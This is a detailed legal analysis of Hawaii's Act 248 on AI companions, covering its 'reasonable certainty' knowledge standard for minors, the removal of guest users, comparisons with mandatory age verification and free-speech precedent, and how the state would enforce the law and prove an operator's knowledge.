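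Claiming ignorance did not always protect companies. In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle a case that the FTC and New York's attorney general brought over YouTube. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and New York Attorney General Reach $170 Million Settlement Against Google*, the FTC based its case that Google had actual knowledge on three kinds of evidence, none of which was a viewer's birth date. Companies that uploaded videos had told Google that the content was for children, Google had itself rated some content as intended for ages 0 to 7, and it had selected videos for its YouTube Kids app. Also in 2019, Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, paid $5.7 million after the FTC alleged that its operators had received thousands of complaints from parents of users under 13.

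The Musical.ly case is more useful for Hawaii than the YouTube case because a parent's complaint can identify a particular child. In the YouTube case, the FTC did not have to show that Google knew any viewer's age, because the federal rule also covers a service that knows it is collecting data through someone else's child-directed channel. Act 248 has no equivalent provision. An operator that labels a cartoon character as suitable for seven-year-olds knows something about its audience but may still be unable to say which users are minors.

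Many services responded to the federal law by asking users' ages and refusing anyone under 13, and children learned to lie about their age. In *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (2011), danah boyd and colleagues surveyed American parents when Facebook's minimum age was 13. More than half of those with a 12-year-old said the child had an account, and many had helped create it. The survey and the FTC cases do not measure how many services never asked users' ages, but they suggest that a company could protect itself at least as well by asking and accepting any answer as by not asking.

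The same is true in Hawaii, so the objection may describe the wrong operator. If a girl chats about sixth grade, an operator that made her tick a box saying "I am 18 or over" can at least point to her answer, which may help it in a doubtful case. An operator that never asked has no such evidence. A company that wanted as few known minors as possible would therefore ask the question in the way most likely to produce a false answer.

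### Guests

An operator can also let people chat without registering. The bill introduced in the Hawaii State Legislature in January expressly covered anyone who used a service "as a guest or through a temporary account". On 10 February Google asked two Senate committees to delete that clause, saying it "isn't workable" because operators could meet the bill's requirements only if the user was logged in.

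This reason is persuasive for only some of the duties. Tools for managing account settings need an account, and a service that keeps no record of a guest can't identify her as thirteen on her next visit. But an operator can show every guest a permanent AI label. If a guest says seriously that she is thirteen, the operator can also, for the rest of that session, filter sexual output and stop the companion from pleading with her to stay. The legislature could have exempted guests from the account tools while still covering them under the rest of the bill.

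Nine days after Google's request, the committees deleted the whole clause. In their report, they described this only as "clarifying" the definition of account holder, although the change removed a group of people from the bill. No later draft restored the clause. The conference committee rewrote the definition in April, but only to replace "account holder" with "user". The Act now covers a person who "has or generates an account or profile".

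The change also affects adults. The Act's protocol on suicide and self-harm responds to "user prompts", so on a literal reading it does not cover a suicidal guest. The general AI notice still covers guests, because that duty refers to "a reasonable person interacting with an AI companion" rather than to a user.

The word "profile" may narrow the gap in the Act's coverage of guests. If a companion identifies a returning guest by her phone and brings up last week's quarrel with her sister, the operator must be storing a record linked to her. The state could fairly call that record a profile, and the guest a user. An operator would answer that the introduced bill treated guests as people without profiles, and that the legislature then removed guests from the bill. But the removed clause described guests who had created neither an account nor a profile, which does not fit a guest whose past conversations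 are stored and used. The guests most clearly outside the Act are those who try a companion once and leave no lasting record.

Advocates noticed this gap while the legislature was still considering the bill. Transformer gave the example that a company might avoid the rules for minors when free users have no registered account, even if it knows that a user is probably a child. Jaisimha called provisions of this kind a "technical loophole". A guest mode avoids the rules more completely than not asking for a birth date, because a guest does not count as a user even if she states her age. Its commercial value is limited, though, because a companion works poorly if it does not remember the people it talks to.

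### The two wordings the legislature did not adopt

Tobin and Jaisimha both recommended replacing "reasonable certainty" with a broader standard such as "should reasonably know in the course of business". They explained that this would hold operators responsible for knowledge they "reasonably could and should have obtained", as well as knowledge they already had. This would have been a constructive-knowledge standard, like those in Connecticut, Georgia and Oregon.

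Jaisimha offered his definition of "knows" as an alternative. Under it, any age the operator already had on record for a user, even in a chat or a marketing label, would automatically have counted as knowledge. Under its final sentence, an operator would not have had to start collecting or accessing data that it did not already have or otherwise collect. The bill would presumably have kept "reasonable certainty" alongside this definition.

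The table shows how each wording would apply to an operator that never asks anyone's age. The column for Act 248 is based on the assumption that certainty depends on evidence, not belief.

| What the operator has | Act 248 | "Should reasonably know" | Definition of "knows" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl's serious statement in chat that she is 13, which nobody has read | Extra duties, probably | Extra duties | Extra duties |
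| A month of her remarks about eighth grade, but no stated age | Extra duties, probably | Extra duties | Extra duties, probably, through "reasonable certainty" |
| A marketing label placing her in a group aged 13 to 17 | Depends on how reliable the label is | Extra duties, probably | Extra duties |
| Nothing about her, but data showing that many users are minors | No extra duties | Arguable | No extra duties |
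| A guest with no account or profile | No extra duties | No extra duties | No extra duties |

Only "should reasonably know" might cover an operator that has no information about a particular girl. Tobin gave the example of a platform that minors use widely and whose own data shows this, and he thought its operator would have difficulty claiming ignorance. But the bill's test was whether "a user" was a minor, and an operator can know that its app has many young users without knowing which users they are. To be safe, the operator would have had to estimate everyone's age or treat everyone as a child.

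Reason Foundation's *Congress doesn’t need to abandon the “actual knowledge” standard* makes this objection to broader standards in federal bills. It argues that legal uncertainty will push companies to collect more data and choose whichever age checks look safest to a regulator, even if those checks are more invasive for users of all ages. This prediction is reasonable, but it has less force where the operator already stores a child's conversations, because noticing that she mentioned being in sixth grade requires no new data.

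Jaisimha's definition avoids that problem but has others. It treats an age stated in chat as known even if the user is playing a character, so an adult who types "I'm 13 and I've just found a dragon's egg" would count as a known minor. If the same adult had also given a birth date, the operator would "know" two incompatible ages, and the definition has no rule for which one prevails. The definition also covers the word "knows", but the duty to give minors an AI notice depends on "actual knowledge". An operator could therefore argue that the definition did not apply to that duty.

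The House Judiciary Committee adopted neither proposal. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1829-26* (2026) lists the committee's amendments, which include deleting "knowingly or intentionally" from the rule against posing as a mental health provider. The committee therefore removed one requirement about an operator's state of mind but kept the knowledge standard for minors without explaining why. The conference committee also kept the standard.

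The Hawaii State Legislature's *HB1782 SD2* (2026), a draft of the rival bill that Tobin preferred, used the same phrase, "knows or has reasonable certainty", as the bill that Google supported. Tobin had asked legislators to change the wording in both bills, although it would have mattered less in the rival bill because that bill required age assurance.

An operator may cite this history to argue that unread evidence does not count. The history is a good argument against requiring operators to seek out information, since the legislature heard that proposal at three hearings and never adopted it. It is a weaker argument against counting information an operator already holds. Legislators may have rejected Jaisimha's definition because it gave a joke the same weight as a birth date, or because they thought "reasonable certainty" already covered strong evidence. A narrower amendment could have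 said that an operator's information includes anything its systems store about a user, whether or not an employee has read it, and left courts to decide how convincing that information is. That amendment would not have helped with the seventeen-year-old who sounds nineteen, but it would have prevented an operator from avoiding its duties to the girl in Kailua by leaving her messages unread.

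## How the standard differs from mandatory age verification

The Hawaii State Legislature decided against requiring age checks in Act 248, although a check might have identified a seventeen-year-old who sounds nineteen. The findings at the start of the act suggest why. The legislature wrote that regulation of AI should balance consumer protection with privacy and "proactively avoid the mandatory collection of data by technology companies", and gave the collection of identity documents to verify age as an example.

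A finding explains a law but imposes no duties. The operative text, in subsections (b) and (d), neither requires nor forbids any particular way of establishing a user's age. An operator may ask every user in Hawaii for a passport, because the finding concerns only what the state should demand. The finding also doesn't excuse an operator from acting on what a user has already told it. It would matter most if the state argued that the knowledge standard requires operators to inspect documents, since a court could cite the finding against that reading.

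The finding also does not apply to all age assurance. An operator that estimates a user's age from conversations it already stores collects no new data, so a later legislature could require such estimates without contradicting the finding. A compulsory selfie is closer to what the legislature had in mind, because the words "such as" extend the finding beyond identity documents.

The last House draft of the bill had no findings, so the conference committee must have added the ones in its own draft. Most of them match, nearly word for word, the findings of House Bill 1782, the rival bill that required age assurance. Act 248 has the sentence about identity documents where House Bill 1782 had a passage praising the benefits of AI and disclaiming any wish to regulate general-purpose tools. The committee apparently worked from the rival bill's findings and added an objection to one kind of age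 check.

### Two people sign up

Hawaii's standard differs from mandatory age verification mainly in how an operator must treat someone whose age it doesn't know. Suppose a 15-year-old girl and a 40-year-old man open accounts on the same companion app, which asks only for an email address. Under Act 248, neither has to prove their age, and both start with the protections that adults receive. The girl receives the additional protections for minors only when the operator knows, or has reasonable certainty, that she is a minor, which may take weeks of conversation.

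A law that mandates age verification can give everyone the minors' version of the companion until they prove they are adults, or it can keep minors out. The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, takes the second approach. As introduced, it would require chatbot companies to verify each user's age with a government identity document or another reliable method, and a typed birth date would not be enough. Companies would then have to bar minors from AI companions.

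| | Act 248 | Minors' version until the user proves adulthood | Minors excluded, as in the GUARD Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the girl must show | Nothing | Nothing, if she accepts the minors' version | Evidence of age, after which the company refuses her |
| What the man must show | Nothing | Evidence of age, if he wants the adult version | Evidence of age, to use the companion at all |
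| Treatment while age is unknown | As an adult | As a minor | No access |
| New data the law requires | None | Evidence of age from people who want the adult version | Evidence of age from everyone |
| Who usually bears an error | A child treated as an adult | An adult treated as a child | An adult shut out |

Under the rule in the middle column, a fifteen-year-old is protected without having to prove her age, so it doesn't matter if she has no driver's license. The man has to prove that he is an adult. If he takes a selfie and the software estimates his age as 33, the error doesn't affect him, because 33 is still over 18. A nineteen-year-old who looks young is more likely to have trouble, as is an adult who has no current identity document or doesn't want to hand one over.

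The operator could store a copy of the man's license, or only a note that he is over 18 while an outside company inspects the license and deletes it. Act 248 regulates neither practice. The legislature removed the bill's limits on personal data, so the Act sets no limit on how long an operator that chooses to collect licenses may keep them.

A check can also wrongly identify a minor as an adult. If the girl photographs her mother's license and the system accepts it, the operator has what looks like reliable evidence that she is an adult. Under Hawaii's standard, her remarks about tenth grade would then have to outweigh a verified document rather than a false birth year or nothing at all. A child who gets past the check may be worse off than one who never faced it, unless the law also requires the operator to reconsider when later evidence suggests that the user is a minor.

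### Laws between the two

California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds starts with a knowledge standard and later requires platforms to determine age. As enacted, it lets a platform show such a feed without a parent's consent until the end of 2026, provided the platform has no actual knowledge that the user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, the platform must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor" to do so, which means that users of unknown age will no longer be treated as adults but as minors.

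Colorado's April draft combined Hawaii's trigger with a duty to estimate or obtain users' ages. In the example above, the operator would have to estimate both users' ages. The man would probably pass without showing identification, since a month of talk about his mortgage is good evidence that he is an adult. The girl's protection would no longer depend on whether the operator had chosen to examine what she wrote. But the operator would have to analyze the man's conversations to reach its estimate, and he might object to that as much as to showing a license.

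Georgia requires operators to check a user's age only before giving access to sexually explicit features. A man can therefore talk to an AI companion about his divorce without identifying himself, unless he also wants explicit material. This limits the intrusion to the content that gives the state its strongest reason for checking. The check doesn't protect a girl whose companion begs her not to go to bed, though Georgia's separate rules for minors might.

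Legislators could also apply a duty to all users, which requires no information about age. Act 248 already does this with its protocol for suicide and self-harm. It could have done the same with the bans on discouraging users from leaving and on unpredictable rewards, and both would then have protected the girl from her first evening. Some adults may enjoy a companion that pleads with them to stay, and they could reasonably object to losing it, but that loss is a much smaller burden than asking a million people for identity documents.

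### House Bill 1782's age assurance clause

Hawaii's proposal for age checks changed repeatedly as the rival bill moved through the legislature. The first House draft of the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence for the Protection of Minors* (2026) applied to any AI companion that "presents a material risk of harm to minors". It required the companion's provider, the bill's term for an operator, to use "reasonable and proportionate age assurance measures" "to prevent access by minors where appropriate". These measures were to be "consistent with privacy and data minimization principles", meaning that a provider should collect only the data needed for the task.

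The draft required no age check for a companion that posed no material risk. If a companion did pose one, the provider had to exclude minors only "where appropriate". A risk was material if a provider could reasonably foresee serious harm to a child's mind, body or development. Passing discomfort and everyday contact with information did not count. A provider would struggle to apply that definition confidently to a product meant to be a child's friend.

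In testimony on 5 March, published by the Hawaii State Legislature (2026), the Department of the Attorney General warned that the definition might not make clear to providers which systems they had to keep minors from using. It recommended naming the categories of service or content that posed the risk. It also raised free-speech objections to the bill's limits on what a companion could say, but not to the age check. The bill's third House draft kept the definition and extended the clause from AI companions to every conversational AI service that posed a material risk.

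The first Senate draft of the Hawaii State Legislature's bill removed the definition, which resolved the problem with it. The clause no longer mentioned keeping anyone out. Instead, it required every provider to use reasonable and proportionate measures "to determine whether a user is a minor", so that the bill's other protections could apply.

That draft also deleted the limits on what providers could do with minors' data. William Caron, who had testified on both bills, objected to the deletion and called those limits the heart of the bill. Under the draft, providers had to learn more about every user's age, but the only rule on the information they gathered to do so was the reference to privacy and data minimization principles.

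In the second Senate draft, the Hawaii State Legislature removed the words "reasonable and proportionate" and required providers to "implement age assurance measures" "to determine whether a user is a minor". The measures still had to be consistent with privacy. The draft also required providers to publish a plan for preventing the unauthorized disclosure or use of sensitive data, including biometric identifiers such as face scans. However, the definition of sensitive data covered only minors, so the plan would not have had to protect a face scan that an adult provided to prove his age.

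Even this last wording did not clearly require identity documents. The bill never defined "age assurance", which in its broadest sense includes typing in a birth date. A provider could have argued that asking for a birth date counted as a measure, but a child can easily enter a false one, so asking does little "to determine" a user's age. Age estimation fits the clause better. The bill also protected providers from liability if they made good-faith, documented efforts to comply, so an honest but wrong estimate probably would not have made a provider liable.

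Other parts of the rival bill also relied less on knowledge. The first House draft required a provider to give the AI notice whenever "a minor interacts with" its service, whether or not the provider knew the user's age. The third House draft replaced this with "knows or has reasonable certainty". All of these drafts required providers to take reasonable measures against generating sexually explicit content "for minors", with no mention of knowledge. A provider that had done nothing to find out users' ages would have struggled to show that its measures were reasonable.

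On 1 April, Tobin asked the House Judiciary Committee to copy the age assurance clause into Senate Bill 3001, in addition to or instead of a broader knowledge standard. He quoted the older wording, which covered only systems that posed a material risk. The committee did not add the clause. The next day he asked two Senate committees to keep it in House Bill 1782, warning that without it the bill's protections "may be void".

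The age assurance clause never became law. The rival bill's second Senate draft still had an effective date of 1 January 2077, the kind of placeholder Hawaii's legislators use while a bill's text remains open, and Governor Green signed Senate Bill 3001 instead. Yet parts of the rival bill, including its findings, reached Act 248. Its second Senate draft also prohibited "personalized outputs to discourage disengagement" after a user says she wants to stop, and Act 248 has nearly the same phrase without either limit. If the conference committee borrowed the findings and this phrase, it can hardly have overlooked the age assurance clause. A court should therefore be very reluctant to read a duty to investigate age into the words "reasonable certainty".

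### What a check would gain and cost

The best argument for a mandatory check is that it protects children from the first session. Under Act 248, a child who gives no birth date has to reveal her age through what she says, and by then the companion may have pleaded with her many times to stay. In testimony collected by the Hawaii State Legislature (2026), Brenna Leasor of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told senators in April that House Bill 1782 was a stronger version of Senate Bill 3001 because age assurance would make it much harder for companies to say they didn't know a user was a child. She also cited her group's finding that 72 percent of teenagers had used AI companions. If that figure is even roughly right, Act 248's protections depend on companies identifying a great many minors one by one.

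In the hypothetical app from the discussion of age estimates, a strict estimation system missed 40,000 of the 100,000 minors. Under a rule that gives everyone the minors' version first, those 40,000 would be protected unless they passed as adults. Some would pass, but a false birth year would not be enough.

It is uncertain how many children would get around an age check. The closest evidence comes from American states that require age checks on pornographic sites. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), David Lang and colleagues studied internet searches in states that had passed these laws. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 percent, while searches for a large site that did not comply rose by 48 percent. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24 percent. The study covered people of all ages, so it does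 not show how many minors avoided the checks, but it does show that a state can drive visitors from companies that obey its law to companies that don't.

Minors' incentives to evade restrictions may differ between AI companions and pornography. A girl who has talked to the same character for a year can't take its memory of her to another app, which gives her a reason to stay and accept the minors' version. If the law excludes her, she loses the character anyway and has good reason to look for a service that doesn't check ages. The evidence on evasion is therefore a stronger objection to a ban than to protective default settings.

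The danger to identity data is better documented. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside customer-service provider may have exposed images of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. Discord had collected the images from people appealing decisions about their age, not through a universal document check. A company can therefore accumulate tens of thousands of identity documents even if it relies mainly on age estimates and asks for a document only when someone disputes the result.

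In the April testimony, the trade association NetChoice told senators that there is no technically viable way to confirm a user's age without involving her identity and personal information. Someone does have to examine evidence of her age, but it doesn't have to be the operator. An outside checker can inspect a license and tell the companion app only that the user is over 18, so the app never learns her name and the checker never sees her conversations. The remaining risk is that the checker keeps a copy of the license or leaks it, as happened with Discord's provider.

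In the same testimony, the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued more carefully that every method of checking age trades accuracy against privacy. It cited a 2022 review by France's data protection authority, which found that none of the methods it examined was at once reliable, available to the whole population and respectful of privacy. The review is four years old, and its conclusion may no longer hold for every method. Its three criteria are still the right ones, and self-declaration, which Act 248 permits, is very unreliable.

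Losing anonymity is more serious with AI companions than with most products because of what people tell them. A man who tells his companion about an affair or a relapse may be willing to give the company his email address but not his legal name. The company can also be sold. Character.AI's pending bankruptcy sale would give the buyer adults' chat histories. If such histories were linked to identity documents, a buyer would have a detailed record of named people's private lives.

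Some teenagers depend on that privacy too. In its testimony supporting House Bill 1782, Hawaii's Office of Wellness and Resilience quoted a warning from the American Psychological Association that chatbots may be some young people's "only private or psychologically safe outlet", particularly in unsafe homes. The office cited this to explain why such children are vulnerable, but it is also a reason not to exclude them. A girl with a violent father may be wrong to rely on a companion, but a law that shut her out would take it away without giving her anything in its place. Her case supports Google's testimony for Senate Bill 3001 that legislation should aim at "protecting kids in the online world, not keeping them from it", though Google has a commercial interest in that position.

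On balance, the case for protective settings by default is much better than the case for exclusion. Most of Act 248's protections for known minors would barely inconvenience an adult who received them by mistake. He would see a label, have access to a timer and get fewer messages discouraging him from ending a conversation. The exception is the restriction on sexual output, which an adult may well want and can generally receive legally. An adult would therefore have a strong reason to undergo an age check only to get sexual output.

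### *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* and companion chat

Sexual material is also where the US Supreme Court has approved mandatory checks. The Texas law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) requires a website to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion proceeds in steps:

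1. A state may keep minors from material that is obscene when judged from a minor's point of view, even if adults have a right to see it.
2. The power to enforce that limit includes the power to require proof of age.
3. Adults have no right to reach such material without proving their age, so the burden on them is incidental to a legitimate rule about minors.
4. Courts should therefore apply intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, and the Texas law passes.

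Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law burdened adults' access to protected speech because of the speech's content and so had to meet strict scrutiny, the most demanding test. She did not rule out that the law would pass.

A state can't easily defend an identity check on all companion chat, because the check would cover speech that the state can't keep from minors. A fifteen-year-old's conversation about a quarrel with her sister, for example, is not obscene for someone her age, and she has a First Amendment right to take part in it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that states may not create new categories of speech to keep from children merely because legislators think the speech is bad for them.

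The one-third threshold is also hard to apply to a companion. Someone can count the videos on a pornographic site, but a companion generates each reply on request, so the proportion of sexual material varies by user and might range from none to nearly all. Georgia's approach of checking age before a user reaches explicit features avoids this problem and stays close to what *Paxton* allows.

Hawaii's Department of the Attorney General made a similar distinction between sexual material and simulated emotional dependence when it cited *Paxton* in February. But its testimony addressed what companions may say, not whether the state may require adults to prove their age before talking to one.

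A state that wanted to check every user's age could answer a free-speech objection in two ways. It could argue that it was regulating a product's design, such as persistent memory and unprompted emotional questions, regardless of what the conversation was about. It could also dispute that a companion's output is speech. In May 2025, the federal judge hearing the Florida mother's lawsuit against Character.AI said she was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The case settled before an appeals court reviewed that view. Even a ruling that the output is not speech would not settle the question, because users are also speaking and have an interest in receiving that output.

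Rulings since *Paxton* point in different directions, and most of them are provisional:

- In August 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law that requires social media platforms to verify ages and obtain parents' consent for minors. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the order but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.
- In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind federal trial courts in Hawaii, upheld most of California's law on addictive feeds against a challenge by NetChoice. It declined to rule on the age assurance requirement because that part had not yet taken effect.
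- In November 2025, the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce limits on children's social media accounts while litigation continued. The majority thought the law was aimed at addictive features and would probably survive intermediate scrutiny.
- In May 2026, the Supreme Court left Texas free to enforce its app-store law during litigation.

The Florida decision is the most helpful to a state that wants to check the ages of companion users, because AI companions, like the platforms in that case, are defined by their features. But a social media feed can carry the same posts without infinite scrolling, whereas emotional questions are much of what makes software a companion. A court could therefore more easily decide that a law against companion features is really a law about what the software says.

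Act 248 avoids this dispute over adults' access because it doesn't require anyone to prove their age. That choice also reduced the constitutional risk, although the legislature's findings mention privacy and not free speech. The act's limits on what a companion may say to a known minor can still face a First Amendment challenge.

### Whether the standard would lead to age checks anyway

If operators respond to Hawaii's standard by checking every user's age, users will face checks that the legislature did not require. The Chamber of Progress argued in March that wording like Hawaii's could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users' behavior.

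In its testimony on House Bill 1782, which used the same standard, NetChoice argued that the bill might create "implicit verification pressure". It said that companies wanting to show good faith would screen users' ages to establish what they knew and didn't know. Facing liability, they would then collect identity data from all their users. NetChoice connected this pressure to the bill's protection for providers that documented good-faith efforts to comply.

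Act 248 gives no immunity to an operator that pays for age checks and keeps careful records, although the records may help it in a particular dispute. The operator also learns that more of its users are minors, and so takes on more duties. The law that passed therefore largely lacks the specific incentive that NetChoice described.

If knowledge standards push companies toward age verification, Hawaii's should do so less than Connecticut's or Oregon's, because it is harder to meet. A faint suspicion that a user is a minor doesn't trigger Act 248's protections, since it falls well short of reasonable certainty. In Connecticut or Oregon, where having reason to know can be enough, an operator with the same suspicion has more reason to check the user's age.

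Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) made a similar complaint about an even higher standard. It argued in February that Washington's bills would push operators toward age verification by giving them heavier duties once they "know" that a user is a minor. Yet Reason Foundation has defended actual knowledge as the better standard for federal law. The two positions are compatible if its main complaint about Washington was vagueness. But if the objection applies even to "knows", it is to treating minors differently at all, and it gives little reason to blame the words "reasonable certainty".

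Experience with federal children's privacy law also counts against the Chamber of Progress's prediction. General-audience services usually responded to that law's actual knowledge standard by asking for a birth date and accepting the answer, without collecting identity documents. Tobin and Jaisimha expected operators in Hawaii to avoid asking at all. Both predictions can come true for different companies, since a small app with little to lose may prefer not to know users' ages, while a large company with cautious lawyers may want a defensible record for every account.

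Even a cautious company does not have to check everyone. It can give doubtful users the minors' settings, or estimate ages from data it already holds and ask for proof only from adults who object. OpenAI's system for ChatGPT works roughly this way. On the hypothetical app with 1,000,000 accounts, the loose setting flagged 135,000 users and the strict one 64,500. Requiring a document or selfie from every flagged user would therefore affect between 6 and 14 percent of users, while a universal check would affect all of them. The company would still collect a large amount of sensitive data, from a number of people comparable to the number involved in Discord's breach.

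The Chamber of Progress's prediction about age verification is most likely to be right for companions that offer sexual role-play or explicit images to adults. Applying the minors' settings to every user whose age is in doubt would remove what those customers pay for, and mistaking a child for an adult would be a disaster for the company regardless of Hawaii's law. Such an operator already has good reason to verify age, and Act 248 adds only a little to it. The prediction is weak for an ordinary companion that remembers its users and asks about their day. The Chamber's concern about data on users' behavior is stronger, because an operator that wants to identify children without asking for documents will have to look more closely at what everyone says.

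## How the protections are enforced and how knowledge would be proved

The legislature relied on Hawaii's general consumer law to enforce Act 248 and created no new agency or penalty. Under subsection (f), any violation "shall constitute an unfair or deceptive act or practice" within the meaning of section 480-2. The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General had proposed that wording in March to match other provisions of chapter 481B of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, which now includes the Act. That chapter already has a general rule to the same effect in *§481B-4 Remedies*.

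In an ordinary deception case, the state has to show that the company's conduct could mislead consumers about something that matters to them. Under Act 248, it should only have to show that the operator broke one of the Act's duties. If an operator knows that a girl is fifteen and its AI companion sends her pleas not to log off, the operator can't defend itself by showing that she was not deceived.

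### The two offices that can sue

Both the attorney general and the director of the Office of Consumer Protection can sue to enforce the Act, although Tobin told the House on 1 April that only the attorney general could enforce the bill. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *§480-2 Unfair competition, practices, declared unlawful* names both officials, and both can collect penalties. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *§487-5 General functions, powers, and duties* also requires the director to investigate suspected violations of consumer law and enforce that law through civil actions.

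The drafting history raises a small doubt about whether both officials can sue. The last House draft expressly authorized them to, but the conference committee deleted that clause, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's report on the final draft. An operator might argue that the committee meant to remove the power, but the deletion affected both officials equally, so that reading would leave nobody able to enforce the Act. The office had also told a House committee on 24 March, in testimony filed with that of the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026), that it already had authority to enforce chapter 481B and wanted the bill to name it only to avoid confusion.

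The director does not report to the attorney general, so the two offices have to agree on who takes a case. Kelley Drye's *State AGs and Consumer Protection*, an account of a talk by officials from both, reports that the state can sue without first warning a company and faces no statute of limitations. Besides penalties, the state can seek restitution for consumers and make a company give up its profits from the violation. Under the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *§487-15 Injunction*, the office can also ask a court to order the conduct to stop, which may matter more to a child still using the companion.

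### Penalties and how to count violations

The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *§480-3.1 Civil penalty* sets a fine of $500 to $10,000 for each violation and counts each day of a violation separately. According to Tobin, the bill had its own penalties in April, limited to $1,000 per violation and $1,000,000 per operator. The conference committee deleted those penalties, which left operators facing a maximum ten times as high for each violation, with no overall cap.

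Suppose an operator has 200 users in Hawaii who gave birth dates showing they are under 18. For 30 days, its companion replies to each of them three times an evening with a plea to stay. The number of violations depends on what a court counts as one violation.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Lowest and highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Each day of the practice | 30 | $15,000 to $300,000 |
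| Each minor on each day | 6,000 | $3 million to $60 million |
| Each reply | 18,000 | $9 million to $180 million |

The Act does not specify which count is right. The duty arises when the operator knows that "a user" is a minor, which favors counting each minor separately. The ban also covers "outputs", so the state could argue for counting each reply. Kelley Drye reports that the office's director said several violations can occur in one day, so the daily rule probably does not limit the state to the first row. The unit may differ for other duties. An operator that never builds the screen-time tools breaks the Act every day, while one that omits the AI notice might break it at each session.

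Hawaii's litigation over the blood thinner Plavix shows how much a penalty depends on what counts as one violation. According to the *FOF COL Order*, the findings and conclusions issued after the case returned to the trial court, the first judge counted 834,012 prescriptions as separate violations and set the penalty at $1,000 each. The Hawaii Supreme Court vacated that penalty because the judge had decided before trial, without hearing the companies' full defense, that the drug's label mattered to consumers. Fortune (2024) reported that another judge ordered the companies to pay $916 million after a second trial, and that they said they would appeal. A prescription is a discrete sale, whereas a companion can produce dozens of replies in an hour. If a court thought $9 million was too much for the conduct in the example, it could not go below $500 per violation, but it could count violations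 by a broader unit.

The owner of a small companion app company may also have to pay a fine personally, even if the company has few assets. In an earlier case, a Hawaii appeals court held that a person who violates section 480-2 while acting for a corporation he owns and runs must pay a separate fine.

### The ban on private lawsuits

Consumers can ordinarily sue over unfair or deceptive practices under Hawaii Revised Statutes §480-13, but nothing in Act 248 creates a private right of action or can "support a private right of action under any other law". If a companion begged a woman's daughter to stay, she could complain to the state but couldn't sue the operator for violating the Act.

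The same words probably bar a rival company from suing. A violation of chapter 481B also counts as an unfair method of competition, and section 480-2 lets "any person" sue over such methods. An operator that obeyed the Act and lost customers to one that didn't might try this, but its claim would rest on a violation of the Act.

Several witnesses opposed the ban. Jaisimha pointed out that California, Washington and Oregon let people sue under their chatbot laws, and said that the technology industry had been neutral on those provisions. Tobin argued that Hawaii was leaving all enforcement to a government office with limited resources. Caron warned that companies might treat an occasional state lawsuit as a cost of doing business. The House wording troubled him most. It began "notwithstanding any other law to the contrary", and he thought it would also protect companies from existing consumer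 law.

The enacted wording is milder, and subsection (h) preserves every duty and remedy under other law. A family can still sue for negligence or over a defective product and use the companion's messages as evidence, but it can't rely on the violation of Act 248 itself. It is less clear whether the family's lawyer could mention the Act to a jury to show that the legislature considered such messages harmful. An operator would object that this uses the Act to "support" the claim.

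For physical or psychological injury, families may lose less from the ban on private suits than its critics feared. The Hawaii Revised Statutes list a federal trial court's decision that sections 480-2 and 480-13 provide no claim for personal injury. If Hawaii's courts agree, the parents of a child who hurt herself could not have recovered damages for that injury under the ordinary consumer right to sue, and the legislature would have had to write a broader one. The greater loss is the deterrent effect of private suits. A reasonable argument for the ban is that private suits over a phrase as unclear as "reasonable certainty" could push operators into checking everyone's age, while public offices can start with clear cases. But that argument depends on the offices having enough staff to bring those cases.

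### What the state has to prove about knowledge

The state does not normally have to prove intent under section 480-2, as the Office of Consumer Protection told the House in testimony. The clause on mental health care no longer includes "knowingly or intentionally", so the state can prove a violation by showing what the operator caused or programmed the companion to say. For the duties to minors, the state also has to prove what the operator knew or was reasonably certain of. The Office of Consumer Protection did not object to that burden in its March or April testimony. The ban on unpredictable rewards also requires proof of intent.

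In a civil case, the state normally has to show that its version of the facts is more likely true than not. This burden of proof does not weaken the Act's standard, because the state would still have to show that the operator more likely than not had reasonable certainty that the girl was a minor. That is harder than showing that she was more likely than not a minor.

The penalty also depends on when the operator knew the user was a minor. Suppose a girl registers as an adult on 1 September and the companion pleads with her every evening that month. Her mother writes to the operator to say she is a minor, and an employee reads and believes the message on 20 September. Only the last ten evenings clearly fall after the operator knew, so at one violation a day the penalty is $5,000 to $100,000. If the companion's memory recorded on 5 September that she was in seventh grade, and other entries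 left no serious doubt about her age, the state could argue that 25 evenings count, which would raise the maximum to $250,000. It would lose that argument if the court required proof that the operator actually believed she was a minor.

The state would look for proof in the operator's own records.

| Record | What it can establish | The operator's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up data | Which birth dates she entered, and when | The date on her account made her an adult |
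| Age scores | How likely the system thought it was that she was a minor, and on which day | The score was uncertain, and any restriction was a precaution |
| Advertising segments | That the company classed her as a teenager | A segment is a guess about a group |
| Support tickets | That a particular employee read her age | Nobody could confirm the report |
| Internal messages | What staff believed and decided | The staff were discussing users in general |

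Sign-up data can include rejected birth dates as well as the final one. If a girl enters a year that makes her 13, is refused, and immediately enters one that makes her 23, a log of both attempts is much better evidence than the adult date alone. Age scores are most useful with their history, including the setting in force on each day and what the system did in response. An advertising segment that labels her a teenager is stronger evidence if the company charged advertisers extra to reach teenagers, because the company would have to explain why it relied on the label to sell advertising but not to protect her.

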